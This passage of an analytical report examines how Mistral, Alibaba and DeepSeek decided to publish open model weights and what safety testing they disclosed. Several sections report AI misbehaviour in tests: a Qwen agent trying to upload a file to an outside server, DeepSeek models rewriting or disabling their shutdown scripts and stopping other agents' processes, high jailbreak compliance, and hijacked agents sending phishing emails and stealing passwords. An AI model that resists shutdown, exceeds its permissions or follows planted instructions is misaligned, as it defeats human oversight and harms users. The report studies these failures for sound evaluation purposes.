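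However, Mistral had promised on the first day of the three-week preview that it would release the weights by the end of the month. It could still have cancelled, but didn't say what result would make it do so. It kept training the model throughout the preview, and the score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, rose from 28% to 41%. The testers therefore spent at least part of the three weeks on a weaker model than the one Mistral published. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the company described its early testers only as governments and enterprises, so outsiders can't judge how qualified they were to look for dangers.

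According to Cornelißen, Mistral said it had observed since the preview that the model could make it easier to attack other people's systems, and that it would tighten the safeguards in the coming months. Maier describes this as actual misuse in live traffic. Mistral still published the weights on 29 October, although it can't impose later fixes on downloaded copies. The misuse may have been minor, but a trial period is supposed to reveal such problems, and Mistral should have explained why this one wasn't a reason to wait.

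### Did Large 4 add much risk?

The best defence of Mistral's record is that its releases carried little marginal risk, because stronger open models usually existed already. Mixtral 8x7B was arguably an exception, as the best open model in the world in December 2023, but it was too weak by today's standards to cause much concern. Large 4 is a better test of this defence because it is recent and Mistral designed it partly for security work.

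| Test | Large 4 | Leading rival among open models compared |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (general ability) | 26 | 32, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
| Artificial Analysis Cyber Index | 51% | 57%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
| CyberGym-E2E (finding, reproducing and patching flaws) | 79% | 79%, MiMo-V2.6-Pro |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding agents) | 41% | 40%, GLM-5.3 |

The defence holds for general ability. According to Maier, Mistral's model card places Large 4 behind the leading Chinese open models. The defence also mostly holds for cybersecurity, although Stock described Large 4 as the best open-weight model "on cyber in particular". A chart in Mistral's release post shows two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of Large 4 on the Cyber Index. An attacker who didn't want to retrain a model also had easier options, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused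 only about half of the malicious requests.

The dates weaken the defence a little. The DeepSeek version in Mistral's chart is labelled 1017, which probably means 17 October. If so, Mistral couldn't have relied on it when promising to publish Large 4, because it hadn't come out yet. The coding lead was very small, and it seemed likely to be brief because Moonshot was planning to release Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 67% on Terminal-Bench, by 4 November.

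Large 4 probably added only a little to the risk of cyberattacks. But this judgment is based on tests of useful security work, and an attack involves other skills, such as moving through a network unnoticed. The scores also don't measure biological or chemical risks. Mistral publicly presented the comparison as a reason to buy, not as evidence that releasing the model was safe. If Mistral achieves its aim of leading the open models, it will no longer be able to use the comparison to argue that a release adds little risk.

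### Answers to the six questions

1. **Does any document treat publishing weights separately from hosting?** Mistral's licences do, for commercial reasons. No public safety document is known to do so.
2. **What capability would stop publication?** Mistral isn't known to have named one.
3. **Did anyone test the model without service-level safeguards, and again after hostile retraining?** Partners tested Large 4 with reduced moderation, which partly answers the first half. The refusal figures don't cover retraining, and there is no known test that does.
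4. **Against which reference models did the developer compare it?** Mistral compared Large 4 with named open models, including GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and several from DeepSeek, on cyber ability and refusals. It used the results to promote the model, not to set a condition for release.
5. **Who approves the release?** Mistral hasn't publicly identified a person or committee with that responsibility.
6. **What does the developer publish about the decision?** For Large 4 it published two detailed blog posts, a model card and a licence, and it admitted that the model could help attackers. It hasn't explained how it weighed that against the benefits.

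## Alibaba's Qwen: frequent open releases and how their safety was reported

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing company, publishes Qwen models in many small and medium sizes. Unlike Mistral, which often opens its strongest model, Alibaba usually offers its largest, sold under the name Max, only through its own servers. It broke that pattern in August 2026, which suggests that it doesn't decide which models to open by how capable they are.

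### Open and closed models

Alibaba tends to release whole families of models. Qwen2.5, from September 2024, came in sizes up to 72 billion parameters, most of them under the Apache 2.0 licence. The Qwen team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes eight more models, all under Apache 2.0. Alibaba released its newest open model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, on 4 December 2026. It accepts text, images and video, and anyone may modify it or use it commercially, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). As its name indicates, the model has about 35 billion parameters and uses roughly 3 billion of them at each step.

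| Model | Released | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Max | January 2025 | Closed |
| Qwen3, eight models of 0.6 to 235 billion parameters | April 2025 | Open, Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3-Max, 1 trillion parameters | September 2025 | Closed |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B and Qwen3-Omni | September 2025 | Open |
| Qwen3.5 series | February 2026 | Open, at least in part |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | April 2026 | Open, Apache 2.0 |
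| Qwen3.7-Max | By May 2026 | Closed |
| Qwen3.8-Max, 2.4 trillion parameters | August 2026 | Open in a text-only version |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | Open |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | By October 2026 | Open |
| Qwen4-Max, 2.4 trillion parameters | November 2026 | Closed |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | December 2026 | Open, Apache 2.0 |

Qwen3.8-Max was the first Max model that anyone could download. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, Alibaba announced it on 2 August and published the weights within a week, shortly after Moonshot announced an even larger open model. Three months later, Alibaba returned to its usual practice and kept Qwen4-Max closed.

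Alibaba said it opened Qwen3 to help others reproduce its work and build on it. It doesn't appear to have explained publicly why most Max models stay closed, or why Qwen3.8-Max was different. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog, interpreted the closed Max line as an attempt to win business customers from Anthropic and OpenAI, which is plausible but only an outsider's guess.

Alibaba withheld Qwen3.7-Max and then, about three months later, published the much stronger Qwen3.8-Max, so a fixed ceiling on general capability can't explain why it withheld the earlier model. In the Qwen3.8 model card, the Qwen team reports that the newer model scored 86.6 against 74.5 on Terminal Bench 2.1, and 56.6 against 21.6 on DeepSWE 1.1, both tests of coding agents. Alibaba might have had a limit on some particular dangerous ability that Qwen3.7-Max exceeded and Qwen3.8-Max didn't, but this seems unlikely,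 and it has announced no such limit.

### Did safety keep Qwen4-Max closed?

If Alibaba withheld any Qwen model's weights because of risk, it was most likely Qwen4-Max. Alibaba said it had removed training data that would make the model better at cyberattacks but kept material that helps defenders find and fix software vulnerabilities. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company also added training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The launch came three weeks after the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that the open Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test.

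Alibaba was evidently thinking about misuse when it launched Qwen4-Max, but it doesn't appear to have linked these safety measures to its decision to keep the weights closed. If anything, the measures would have made releasing the weights easier to justify, because removing hazardous training data does more to protect a downloaded model than a filter on Alibaba's servers. How much more is uncertain in cybersecurity, where finding a flaw is the first step in both attacking a system and repairing it. The commercial explanation is simpler, since Alibaba had kept earlier Max models closed without announcing any such measures.

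It is also unclear whether the measures cover Qwen4-35B-A3B. The model has the same basic architecture as Qwen4-Max, but that doesn't establish that Alibaba trained it on the same filtered data. Filtering matters more for the smaller model, because it is the one people can download and retrain.

### What Alibaba tested and published

The Qwen3 report covers the models' abilities in detail but contains very little about safety. The Qwen team compares its finished models on 23 public benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, coding, tool use and many languages. The team calls five of them "alignment" tests, but these measure whether the model follows instructions, gives answers people prefer and writes well. None of the 23 measures whether a model refuses harmful requests or how much it could help someone carry out an attack.

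The Qwen3 team built a system that labelled more than 30 trillion tokens (fragments of text) by educational value, field, domain and safety, and used the labels to filter and mix the training data. Alibaba could have removed dangerous material this way. However, its description of the process doesn't define unsafe material or report what the filtering achieved, so readers can't tell whether Qwen3 lacks any hazardous knowledge.

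The larger Qwen3 models finished training with reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for good answers on more than 20 kinds of task. The Qwen3 report lists the abilities this stage was meant to improve: following instructions, keeping to a format, matching people's preferences, using tools, and specialised uses such as answering from retrieved documents. The list doesn't include refusing dangerous requests. Qwen3 may still have had refusal training, perhaps as part of matching people's preferences, but the report doesn't give enough evidence to rely on that.

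Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models came to a similar view when it scored Alibaba's disclosures about Qwen3. The *Alibaba Transparency Report* gives the company credit for publishing capability tests, but none for disclosing the risks it considered, because the researchers found only "scattered references to general safety considerations". They also found no information on whether Alibaba gave anyone early or special access to the model. If outside testers examined Qwen3 before its release, Alibaba didn't disclose it.

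This silence mattered because Qwen3 was so capable. The team presented its largest model as the best open model overall, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 on 17 of the 23 benchmarks. To argue that the release posed little marginal risk, the team would therefore have needed test results showing that this lead didn't extend to dangerous tasks.

By August 2026 the capability tests had become much harder, but the model card for Qwen3.8 still reported no safety tests. It has 31 sets of scores, including results on health, law and finance, but none on hazardous biology, offensive hacking or refusals. The closest it comes to covering bad behaviour is a footnote on a coding test, which says the team blocked certain commands so that models couldn't download the software they were supposed to write.

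The comparison models on the card also changed. Apart from Qwen3.7-Max, all are leading closed American models: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Qwen3.8-Max outscored both Claude models on Terminal Bench and all three American models on PaperBench, which tests whether a model can reproduce AI research. The American companies could monitor their models and ban users, but Alibaba was releasing a model with comparable coding skill for download. This made tests of dangerous capability much more important than they had been for Qwen3, though it doesn't prove the release was dangerous.

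Such tests would naturally belong in a frontier safety framework. Alibaba was not among the twelve companies that METR counted as having published one, though it could have written one since or kept one private. It did sign voluntary safety commitments alongside other Chinese AI companies in December 2024.

### Qwen3Guard and the downloader who leaves it off

Alibaba released a separate safety tool, Qwen3Guard, in September 2025. McGuinness notes in *Qwen Goes to the Max* that it was the Qwen team's first guardrail model. A guardrail model classifies each user request and each of the main model's answers as acceptable or not. The company running the service decides what to block.

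According to BestHub's *Inside Qwen’s Midnight Release*, Qwen3Guard comes in three sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, covers 119 languages and dialects, and sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe. The controversial category is useful because a children's education service and a crime-fiction website would probably want different limits. One variant, Guard-Stream, checks each token while the main model is still writing, so a service can stop a harmful answer partway through.

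The smallest version adds little to the cost of running a large model, and the language coverage matches Qwen3's. But Qwen works without it, so it offers no protection against a downloader who doesn't install it.

A developer could also use a guardrail model during training to reward the main model for refusing. The tendency to refuse would then be part of the weights, and so present even for downloaders who choose not to run the guardrail, although further training could remove it.

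A filter for harmful text may also miss some problems with agents, such as the upload that Cohere reported. Sending a file to a server is ordinary, and whether it is harmful depends on the file, the server and what the user wanted. Stopping such an upload would probably require limits on the agent's network access, which again depend on the person running the model.

### Why open weights suit a cloud company

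Alibaba rents out computing power, so it can profit from a model it gives away. Developers who learn to use a free Qwen model may later pay Alibaba to run it for thousands of customers instead of buying their own hardware.

In the model card for Qwen3.8, the team recommends using the model through an API and directs readers to Qwen Cloud. Unlike the downloadable version, the hosted version accepts images, lets users turn off step-by-step reasoning, handles longer documents by default and includes built-in tools. At one byte per parameter, the downloadable version's 2.4 trillion parameters take up about 2.4 terabytes, far more than a single graphics card can hold. Most people who want to use it will therefore have to pay a company to run it, and Alibaba hopes they will choose its service.

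The free weights of Alibaba's smaller models also help to advertise its cloud and hardware. A compressed version of Qwen4-35B-A3B can run on one graphics card, but Alibaba also offered the model on its own platform the day it released the weights, using chips from its subsidiary T-Head (Eastmoney's *阿里开源Qwen4中等尺寸模型* (2026)). Alibaba earns money more directly from Qwen4-Max, charging $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens.

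There is nothing wrong with this commercial motive, and it has given researchers and small companies many useful models, but it is different from a judgement about safety. A company deciding on commercial grounds weighs the extra customers a release would bring against the sales it would lose. It would withhold a harmless model because it sells well, or publish a dangerous one because it attracts developers. Commercial and safety judgements would often lead to the same decision, because the largest model tends to be both the most valuable and the most capable. They differ when a rival's release makes openness more attractive, as Moonshot's may have done in August 2026, because the rival's timing changes the business case without making Alibaba's model any safer.

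The business case for open releases could also weaken. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) calls the long-term viability of such strategies uncertain and finds no guarantee that the Chinese government will keep supporting open models. Alibaba might then close more of its models for reasons unrelated to risk, as it may already have done with Qwen4-Max.

### How copies spread

Within a few weeks of the Qwen3.8 release, others were distributing their own versions. On 27 August the chipmaker NVIDIA published a compressed version, *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B-NVFP4* (2026). An individual user, dudeman2512, offered several more in *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B-FP8*, having converted the files piece by piece so that the full model never had to fit in memory. Another user, Rab007, reposted the model as *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B*, with Alibaba's description. NVIDIA also offers developers tools for training the downloaded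 weights further.

If Alibaba then found a serious fault and replaced the files on its official page, these other versions would stay unchanged until their owners updated them. Owners of modified models would also have to redo their changes on the corrected weights.

Some Qwen derivatives become well known in their own right. DeepSeek built several small versions of R1 on Qwen, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and the Qwen team later compared Qwen3 with them in its tests. A user who chooses one of these models may think of it as DeepSeek's and never see a warning from Alibaba.

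Download counts are a poor guide to this spread. Alibaba's page for the largest Qwen3.8 model showed only 978 downloads in a month, fewer than xAI's Grok 2.5, probably because so few people can run it. But one download could come from a hosting company with thousands of customers, and the count leaves out copies downloaded from other accounts. Usage figures suggest a much larger audience for open models of this kind. According to Mozilla, seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, were Chinese open-weight models in August 2026. That figure covers several companies, so it doesn't measure Qwen's reach alone.

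### Answers to the six questions

1. **Does any document treat publishing weights separately from hosting?** The Qwen3.8 model card does, but only to explain which features each version has. No public safety document from Alibaba is known to do so.
2. **What capability would stop publication?** Alibaba isn't known to have named one.
3. **Did anyone test the model without service-level safeguards, and again after hostile retraining?** Alibaba reported no dangerous-capability tests of either kind in the Qwen3 benchmarks or on the Qwen3.8 card. Casper and colleagues also found no mention of hostile retraining in Qwen3's documentation.
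4. **Against which reference models did the developer compare it?** The team compared Qwen3 with open and closed models, and Qwen3.8 mostly with closed American ones. Both comparisons were about useful abilities.
5. **Who approves the release?** Alibaba hasn't publicly identified anyone. Bai, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, credit just over a hundred contributors to an open model that reads images, but list them alphabetically without giving their roles.
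6. **What does the developer publish about the decision?** It publishes weights, licences, detailed capability scores and instructions for use. For Qwen4-Max it also described some safety measures, but it doesn't appear to have explained how it decides which models to open.

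## DeepSeek's open reasoning models, January 2025 to November 2026

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, is more open than Alibaba. DeepSeek says in its statement *Model Mechanism and Training Methods* that it publishes the weights of all its models under the MIT licence, so it has no equivalent of Alibaba's closed Max line. By the end of November 2026, the public knew more about how DeepSeek's models behave without filters than about how xAI's, Mistral's or Alibaba's do. But the main results on this behaviour appeared months after the weights, too late to affect the decision to publish them.

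### How DeepSeek made R1

DeepSeek-R1, published in January 2025, is a reasoning model that writes out its working at length before it answers. According to DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model solved 79.8% of the problems in an American mathematics contest for high-school students, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's closed model o1. Within days of its release, it tied with two closed models for first place in one of Chatbot Arena's rankings, which are based on users' votes.

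DeepSeek began with V3-Base, a base model of 671 billion parameters, and trained it by reinforcement learning. For each question the model wrote a group of answers. A program rewarded each answer for being correct and for following a set format, and DeepSeek then compared each reward *r* with the rest of its group:

*A* = (*r* − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

The training made answers with a positive *A* more likely and the others less likely. If 4 answers out of 16 are right and a right answer earns one point, each right answer has an *A* of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Nobody gave the model examples of good reasoning, but over thousands of training steps its reasoning grew longer and its score on the mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

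DeepSeek called the result R1-Zero and published its weights too. Its training rewarded only correctness and format, so it did not teach the model to refuse dangerous requests.

R1-Zero's output also mixed languages and was hard to read. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable examples of long reasoning. It repeated the reinforcement learning, then fine-tuned V3-Base again on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced by the partly trained model. A last round of reinforcement learning rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. For harmlessness, DeepSeek judged the reasoning as well as the final answer, which is sensible because a model can write out dangerous details before it declines.

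DeepSeek used the same 800,000 examples to fine-tune six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, a technique called distillation. It left further reinforcement learning to other researchers, so the small models did not go through the stage that rewarded R1 for harmlessness. They may have learned some refusals from the examples, but five of the six seem to have started as raw base models, and far more people can run the small models than can run R1.

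### Safety in the first paper

The January 2025 version of the paper says very little about safety. It describes the harmlessness stage and one side effect. R1 scored 63.7% on a test of factual questions in Chinese, below the older V3, because after safety training it refused to answer some of them. DeepSeek estimated that R1 would have scored over 70% without that training. The paper doesn't list the refused questions, but on a test of this kind they may have been more about Chinese politics than weapons.

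DeepSeek compared R1 with other models on about 20 benchmarks, none of which measured harmful answers or dangerous abilities. This omission was hard to defend because DeepSeek couldn't have argued that an equally capable open model was already available. By its own account, no earlier published method had matched o1's general reasoning.

### The later safety report

In September 2025 DeepSeek published a revised and expanded account of R1 in *Nature*. It includes a long safety report in which DeepSeek acknowledges that open release brings risks of misuse.

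The report first describes the filter on DeepSeek's own service. A program checks each user's message against a list of sensitive keywords. If there is a match, it sends the conversation to DeepSeek-V3 with a set of safety standards, and the service can withdraw the answer if V3 finds a violation. DeepSeek printed the instructions for V3 in full and recommended that anyone offering R1 to the public build a similar filter. This guidance is more useful than the licence for Grok 2.5, in which xAI simply told downloaders to add filters.

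DeepSeek then tested R1 with and without the filter. Its staff wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm, including terrorism, drug manufacture and cybercrime, and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions in the two languages. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was safe, unsafe or a refusal, and agreed with human judges more than 95% of the time on a sample. To test jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, DeepSeek combined the questions at random with 2,232 jailbreak templates.

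| Model | Unsafe answers to plain questions | Unsafe answers after a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5 (72 billion parameters) | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

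DeepSeek concluded that open models such as its own and Qwen are more vulnerable to jailbreaks than closed ones, because people who run them locally don't have a hosted service's filter. R1's results fit that conclusion. A downloaded copy gave unsafe answers to about 86% of jailbreak attempts, compared with about 4% for the hosted service.

Qwen2.5's results don't fit it. Its rate of unsafe answers was almost the same as GPT-4o's and only a little above Claude's, even though the closed models' results reflected any filters their developers used. R1 is the unusual model in the table. V3 came from the same base model and gave unsafe answers less than half as often, so something in R1's own training probably made it easier to jailbreak. The long reasoning training is the most obvious possible cause, but DeepSeek didn't run an experiment to isolate its effect.

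With the filter running, the service refused 87.3% of the jailbreak prompts and 27.3% of the plain questions, many of which a model could have answered safely with a warning.

On HarmBench, a public test of responses to harmful requests, R1 scored 35.0 out of 100 for safety without the filter and 89.3 with it. DeepSeek blamed the low score mainly on copyright, because R1 readily wrote out song lyrics. That is a reasonable explanation for the HarmBench score, but it can't account for the jailbreak results, which came from DeepSeek's own questions.

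These tests show much more about refusals than about severe risk. An answer about explosives counts as unsafe whether or not its instructions would work, so the percentages don't show how much R1 would help someone build a weapon. DeepSeek also reported no safety results for the six distilled models, or for R1 after hostile retraining. It took some of the comparison figures from a public leaderboard in April 2025, three months after publishing the weights, so at least those figures couldn't have informed the release.

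### Why DeepSeek publishes its weights

DeepSeek gives general reasons for opening its models. In the R1 paper, it says it did so to support researchers, who it expected would use R1 to train better small models. R1's MIT licence allows this, unlike xAI's licence for Grok 2.5. *Model Mechanism and Training Methods* says the company wants to promote "technological inclusivity through openness, transparency, and security".

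DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that keeping technology secret gives only a short-lived advantage in a fast-changing field, and that publishing it earns respect and helps attract talented people. He also said DeepSeek would not switch to closed models.

None of these reasons depends on what a particular model can do. DeepSeek also writes that "the technology itself is neutral; risks arise from its practical application." Like the similar view of Mistral's chief executive, this view of risk gives no reason to withhold weights.

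In the same statement, DeepSeek says it assesses its models for safety, tests them with red teams and has an internal system for managing risk, but it gives no results. It also says it filters hate speech, pornography, violence, spam and possible copyright violations out of its training data. It doesn't mention removing material on hazardous biology, chemistry or hacking, which would do the most to make a downloaded model safer.

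### From V3.1 to V4.1

DeepSeek released several stronger models after R1, and most of the safety evidence about them came from other organisations.

| Model | Released | Licence | Known safety evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3.1 | August 2025 | MIT | US government tests in September 2025 |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | MIT | Apparently no tests before release |
| V4 Pro, preview version | April 2026 | MIT, under DeepSeek's general policy | Compared with its successor in November 2026 |
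| V4 Pro 0813 | August 2026 | MIT | Tests that DeepSeek commissioned, published in November 2026 |
| V4.1 Flash 1017 | October 2026 | Probably MIT | Tests by a Beijing safety group in October 2026 |

DeepSeek isn't known to have published tests of dangerous capabilities with any of these models. When V3.2 came out, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* described it as competitive with the best American models but found no sign that DeepSeek had tested its safety before release. The company may have tested it privately, as its general statement implies. But the R1 paper had appeared in *Nature* about ten weeks before V3.2 came out, so DeepSeek clearly knew how to run and report such tests.

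The August version of V4 Pro replaced the preview, according to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*. An it-daily news article, also titled *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, reported that DeepSeek briefly announced "significantly improved agentic capabilities" on its website and then removed the note. The article called the model's general test results mixed but said it was impressive at detecting security vulnerabilities. When a model improves at that skill, its developer should check for misuse before publishing the weights.

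### The US government's tests

The most detailed early outside tests of DeepSeek's models came from the US government, which regards the company as a rival. On 30 September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reported on R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them on 19 benchmarks with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4.

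NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests after a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions to divert an AI agent from its user's task. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

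The government had an interest in the outcome, since the Commerce Department promotes American companies. President Trump's AI Action Plan had ordered CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the report showed "American AI dominates" and said that relying on foreign AI is dangerous.

The jailbreak result is still credible, because DeepSeek had reported a very similar result for its own model two weeks earlier. The two sets of tests used different prompts and different versions of R1, so there is no reason to expect 85.9% and 94% to match exactly. The hijacking result has no such support from DeepSeek.

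CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The jailbreak and hijacking results therefore apply to the downloaded models, as does the finding that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones did. These results don't show how DeepSeek's app would respond. With its filter running, the app would probably have refused many more of the malicious requests. NIST's announcement has no findings about the app, such as where it stores users' data.

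This method is right for judging an open release, but it makes the comparison with GPT-5 and Opus 4 less fair, because those models are available only as hosted services. The fairest comparison would be with gpt-oss, whose weights are also public, but the announcement gives only a combined figure for the American models.

CAISI returned to DeepSeek in the spring of 2026, when it ran the preview of V4 Pro on rented graphics processors. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published on 1 May, covers ability and cost and has no jailbreak or hijacking results. The centre used nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined them with a statistical model that gives each AI model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*:

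probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

CAISI then converted ability to a scale on which every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had roughly 12 times V4 Pro's odds of solving any given task. CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier and close to GPT-5 in ability. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose had suggested a gap of about two months.

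There are good reasons to trust CAISI's estimate more. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and some weren't public, so DeepSeek couldn't have trained on their answers. CAISI also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than the comparable GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, even though that result didn't favor American companies.

The lag behind closed models doesn't measure marginal risk, however. V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested, and Chinese companies made many of the strongest open models, so its release may well have increased what a downloader could do. V4 Pro solved an estimated 32% of difficult hacking challenges, against 46% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 71% for GPT-5.5. CAISI didn't report a score for any other open model, so its results don't show how much risk DeepSeek added.

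### Rewriting the shutdown script

In November 2026, the safety organisation Concordia AI published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, which DeepSeek had commissioned. The report says that DeepSeek had no part in designing or running the tests, couldn't veto the findings and agreed the fee in advance. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control, and compares the model with the V4 Pro preview, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

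The result that attracted the most attention came from a test of whether the model resists being shut down. In a typical test of this kind, an AI agent learns mid-task that a script will soon shut it down, and it has enough access to the computer to edit that script. V4 Pro 0813 rewrote the script to avoid shutdown in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them.

Concordia AI warns that the model often showed signs of recognising that it was being tested, which could bias both percentages in either direction. The model might have behaved better than it would in real work, or treated the script as part of a puzzle. The organisation's summary also doesn't give the number of cases. With 25 in each condition, the result would be 10 rewrites against 3, and chance could explain a good part of the gap, though it could not if there were several hundred.

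A separate test in October, by the Beijing group Fangcun AI, makes the behaviour itself easier to believe. *DeepSeek desactiva su propio apagado en 39% de tests* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model tested, V4.1 Flash 1017, disabled its shutdown script in 39% of runs when it had received only a warning, and in 2% to 2.56% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. In some runs it also stopped other agents' processes to free up memory. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) adds that the model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions but could still exploit gaps in monitoring.

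Fangcun's result suggests that the model was mostly trying to finish its task and treated the shutdown as an obstacle, since one extra sentence would probably not remove a strong drive to preserve itself. That is somewhat reassuring, but a company that runs many agents will sometimes forget to include that sentence. Concordia also found that V4 Pro had only a limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act secretly for long periods, so the immediate danger is an agent that is hard to stop during ordinary work.

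### What the gap means for a downloaded copy

Concordia tested V4 Pro through an API, not as a downloaded copy. Concordia's results without guardrails are still the closest guide to a downloaded copy, because people who run the model on their own hardware decide whether to add guardrails. *DeepSeek無護欄 4成改寫關機腳本* (范, 2026) makes this point, and Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) raised the same concern for companies that host the model themselves.

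The gap is a practical problem that those companies can remedy. They don't want an agent that edits its own shutdown script, so they have good reason to add guardrails, write clear instructions and keep the script where the agent can't change it. But they need to know about the problem first, and DeepSeek helped by commissioning the test.

Concordia's jailbreak results are more relevant to attackers. When testers adapted their attacks to the model's defences, its safety scores fell by about 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, most in biology, but that improvement doesn't apply to a copy an attacker controls. Concordia's summary doesn't mention hostile retraining.

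The danger in that case is limited by what the model can do. Concordia AI found V4 Pro 0813 less dangerous than the best closed and open models in all five areas. It could help users find and exploit software flaws but couldn't complete an attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat human baselines on some tests and might help users troubleshoot laboratory work and interpret DNA and protein sequences.

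This is a much better argument for the release than any DeepSeek had offered before. It compares the model with named open rivals on dangerous tasks, which neither Mistral nor Alibaba had done to the same extent. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were already public when Concordia reported, so an attacker had at least one stronger option. But DeepSeek had published the weights on 13 August, more than three months before this evidence.

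### Answers to the six questions, as of 30 November 2026

1. **Does any document treat publishing weights separately from hosting?** The R1 safety report does in part, because it gives results with and without DeepSeek's filter and advises people who host the model. It sets no separate conditions for publishing weights. DeepSeek released a policy that does so three days later.
2. **What capability would stop publication?** DeepSeek had named none.
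3. **Did anyone test the model without service-level safeguards, and again after hostile retraining?** DeepSeek tested R1 without its filter, CAISI tested downloaded weights, and Concordia tested V4 Pro 0813 without guardrails. All three reported after the weights were public. No results after hostile retraining are known.
4. **Against which reference models did the developer compare it?** DeepSeek compared R1's safety with that of four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, and with its own V3. Concordia compared V4 Pro 0813 with its predecessor, two open rivals and one closed model. DeepSeek hadn't made any of these comparisons a condition for release.
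5. **Who approves the release?** DeepSeek hadn't publicly identified anyone.
6. **What does the developer publish about the decision?** It published weights, licences and technical reports, and later some unflattering safety results. It hadn't explained why it judged any particular model safe to release.

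## DeepSeek's December 2026 policy on releasing weights

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published the 12-page "DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary" in the Transparency Center on its website. DeepSeek had previously said it published the weights of every model, but in this policy it set out for the first time when it would keep them private. xAI, Mistral and Alibaba aren't known to have published anything comparable.

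The document was gone from the website by the next day, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a Chinese news article with screenshots of the page before and after. The article gives no reason for the removal and describes the policy from copies that other users had saved. 赵 (2026) points out in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* that the text is a public summary of an internal framework. DeepSeek may therefore still be following the rules, or it may be correcting or reconsidering them. Until it explains the removal, outsiders can't be sure which version it considers itself bound by.

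### A different view of risk

DeepSeek begins the policy by reaffirming its commitment to open weights. Most of its reasons are familiar ones about research, economic innovation, outside scrutiny and local control of data. It also argues that open weights help defence, because people protecting a network can adapt a model to their own needs if they have its weights, and because society depends less on any single provider when open models exist alongside closed ones.

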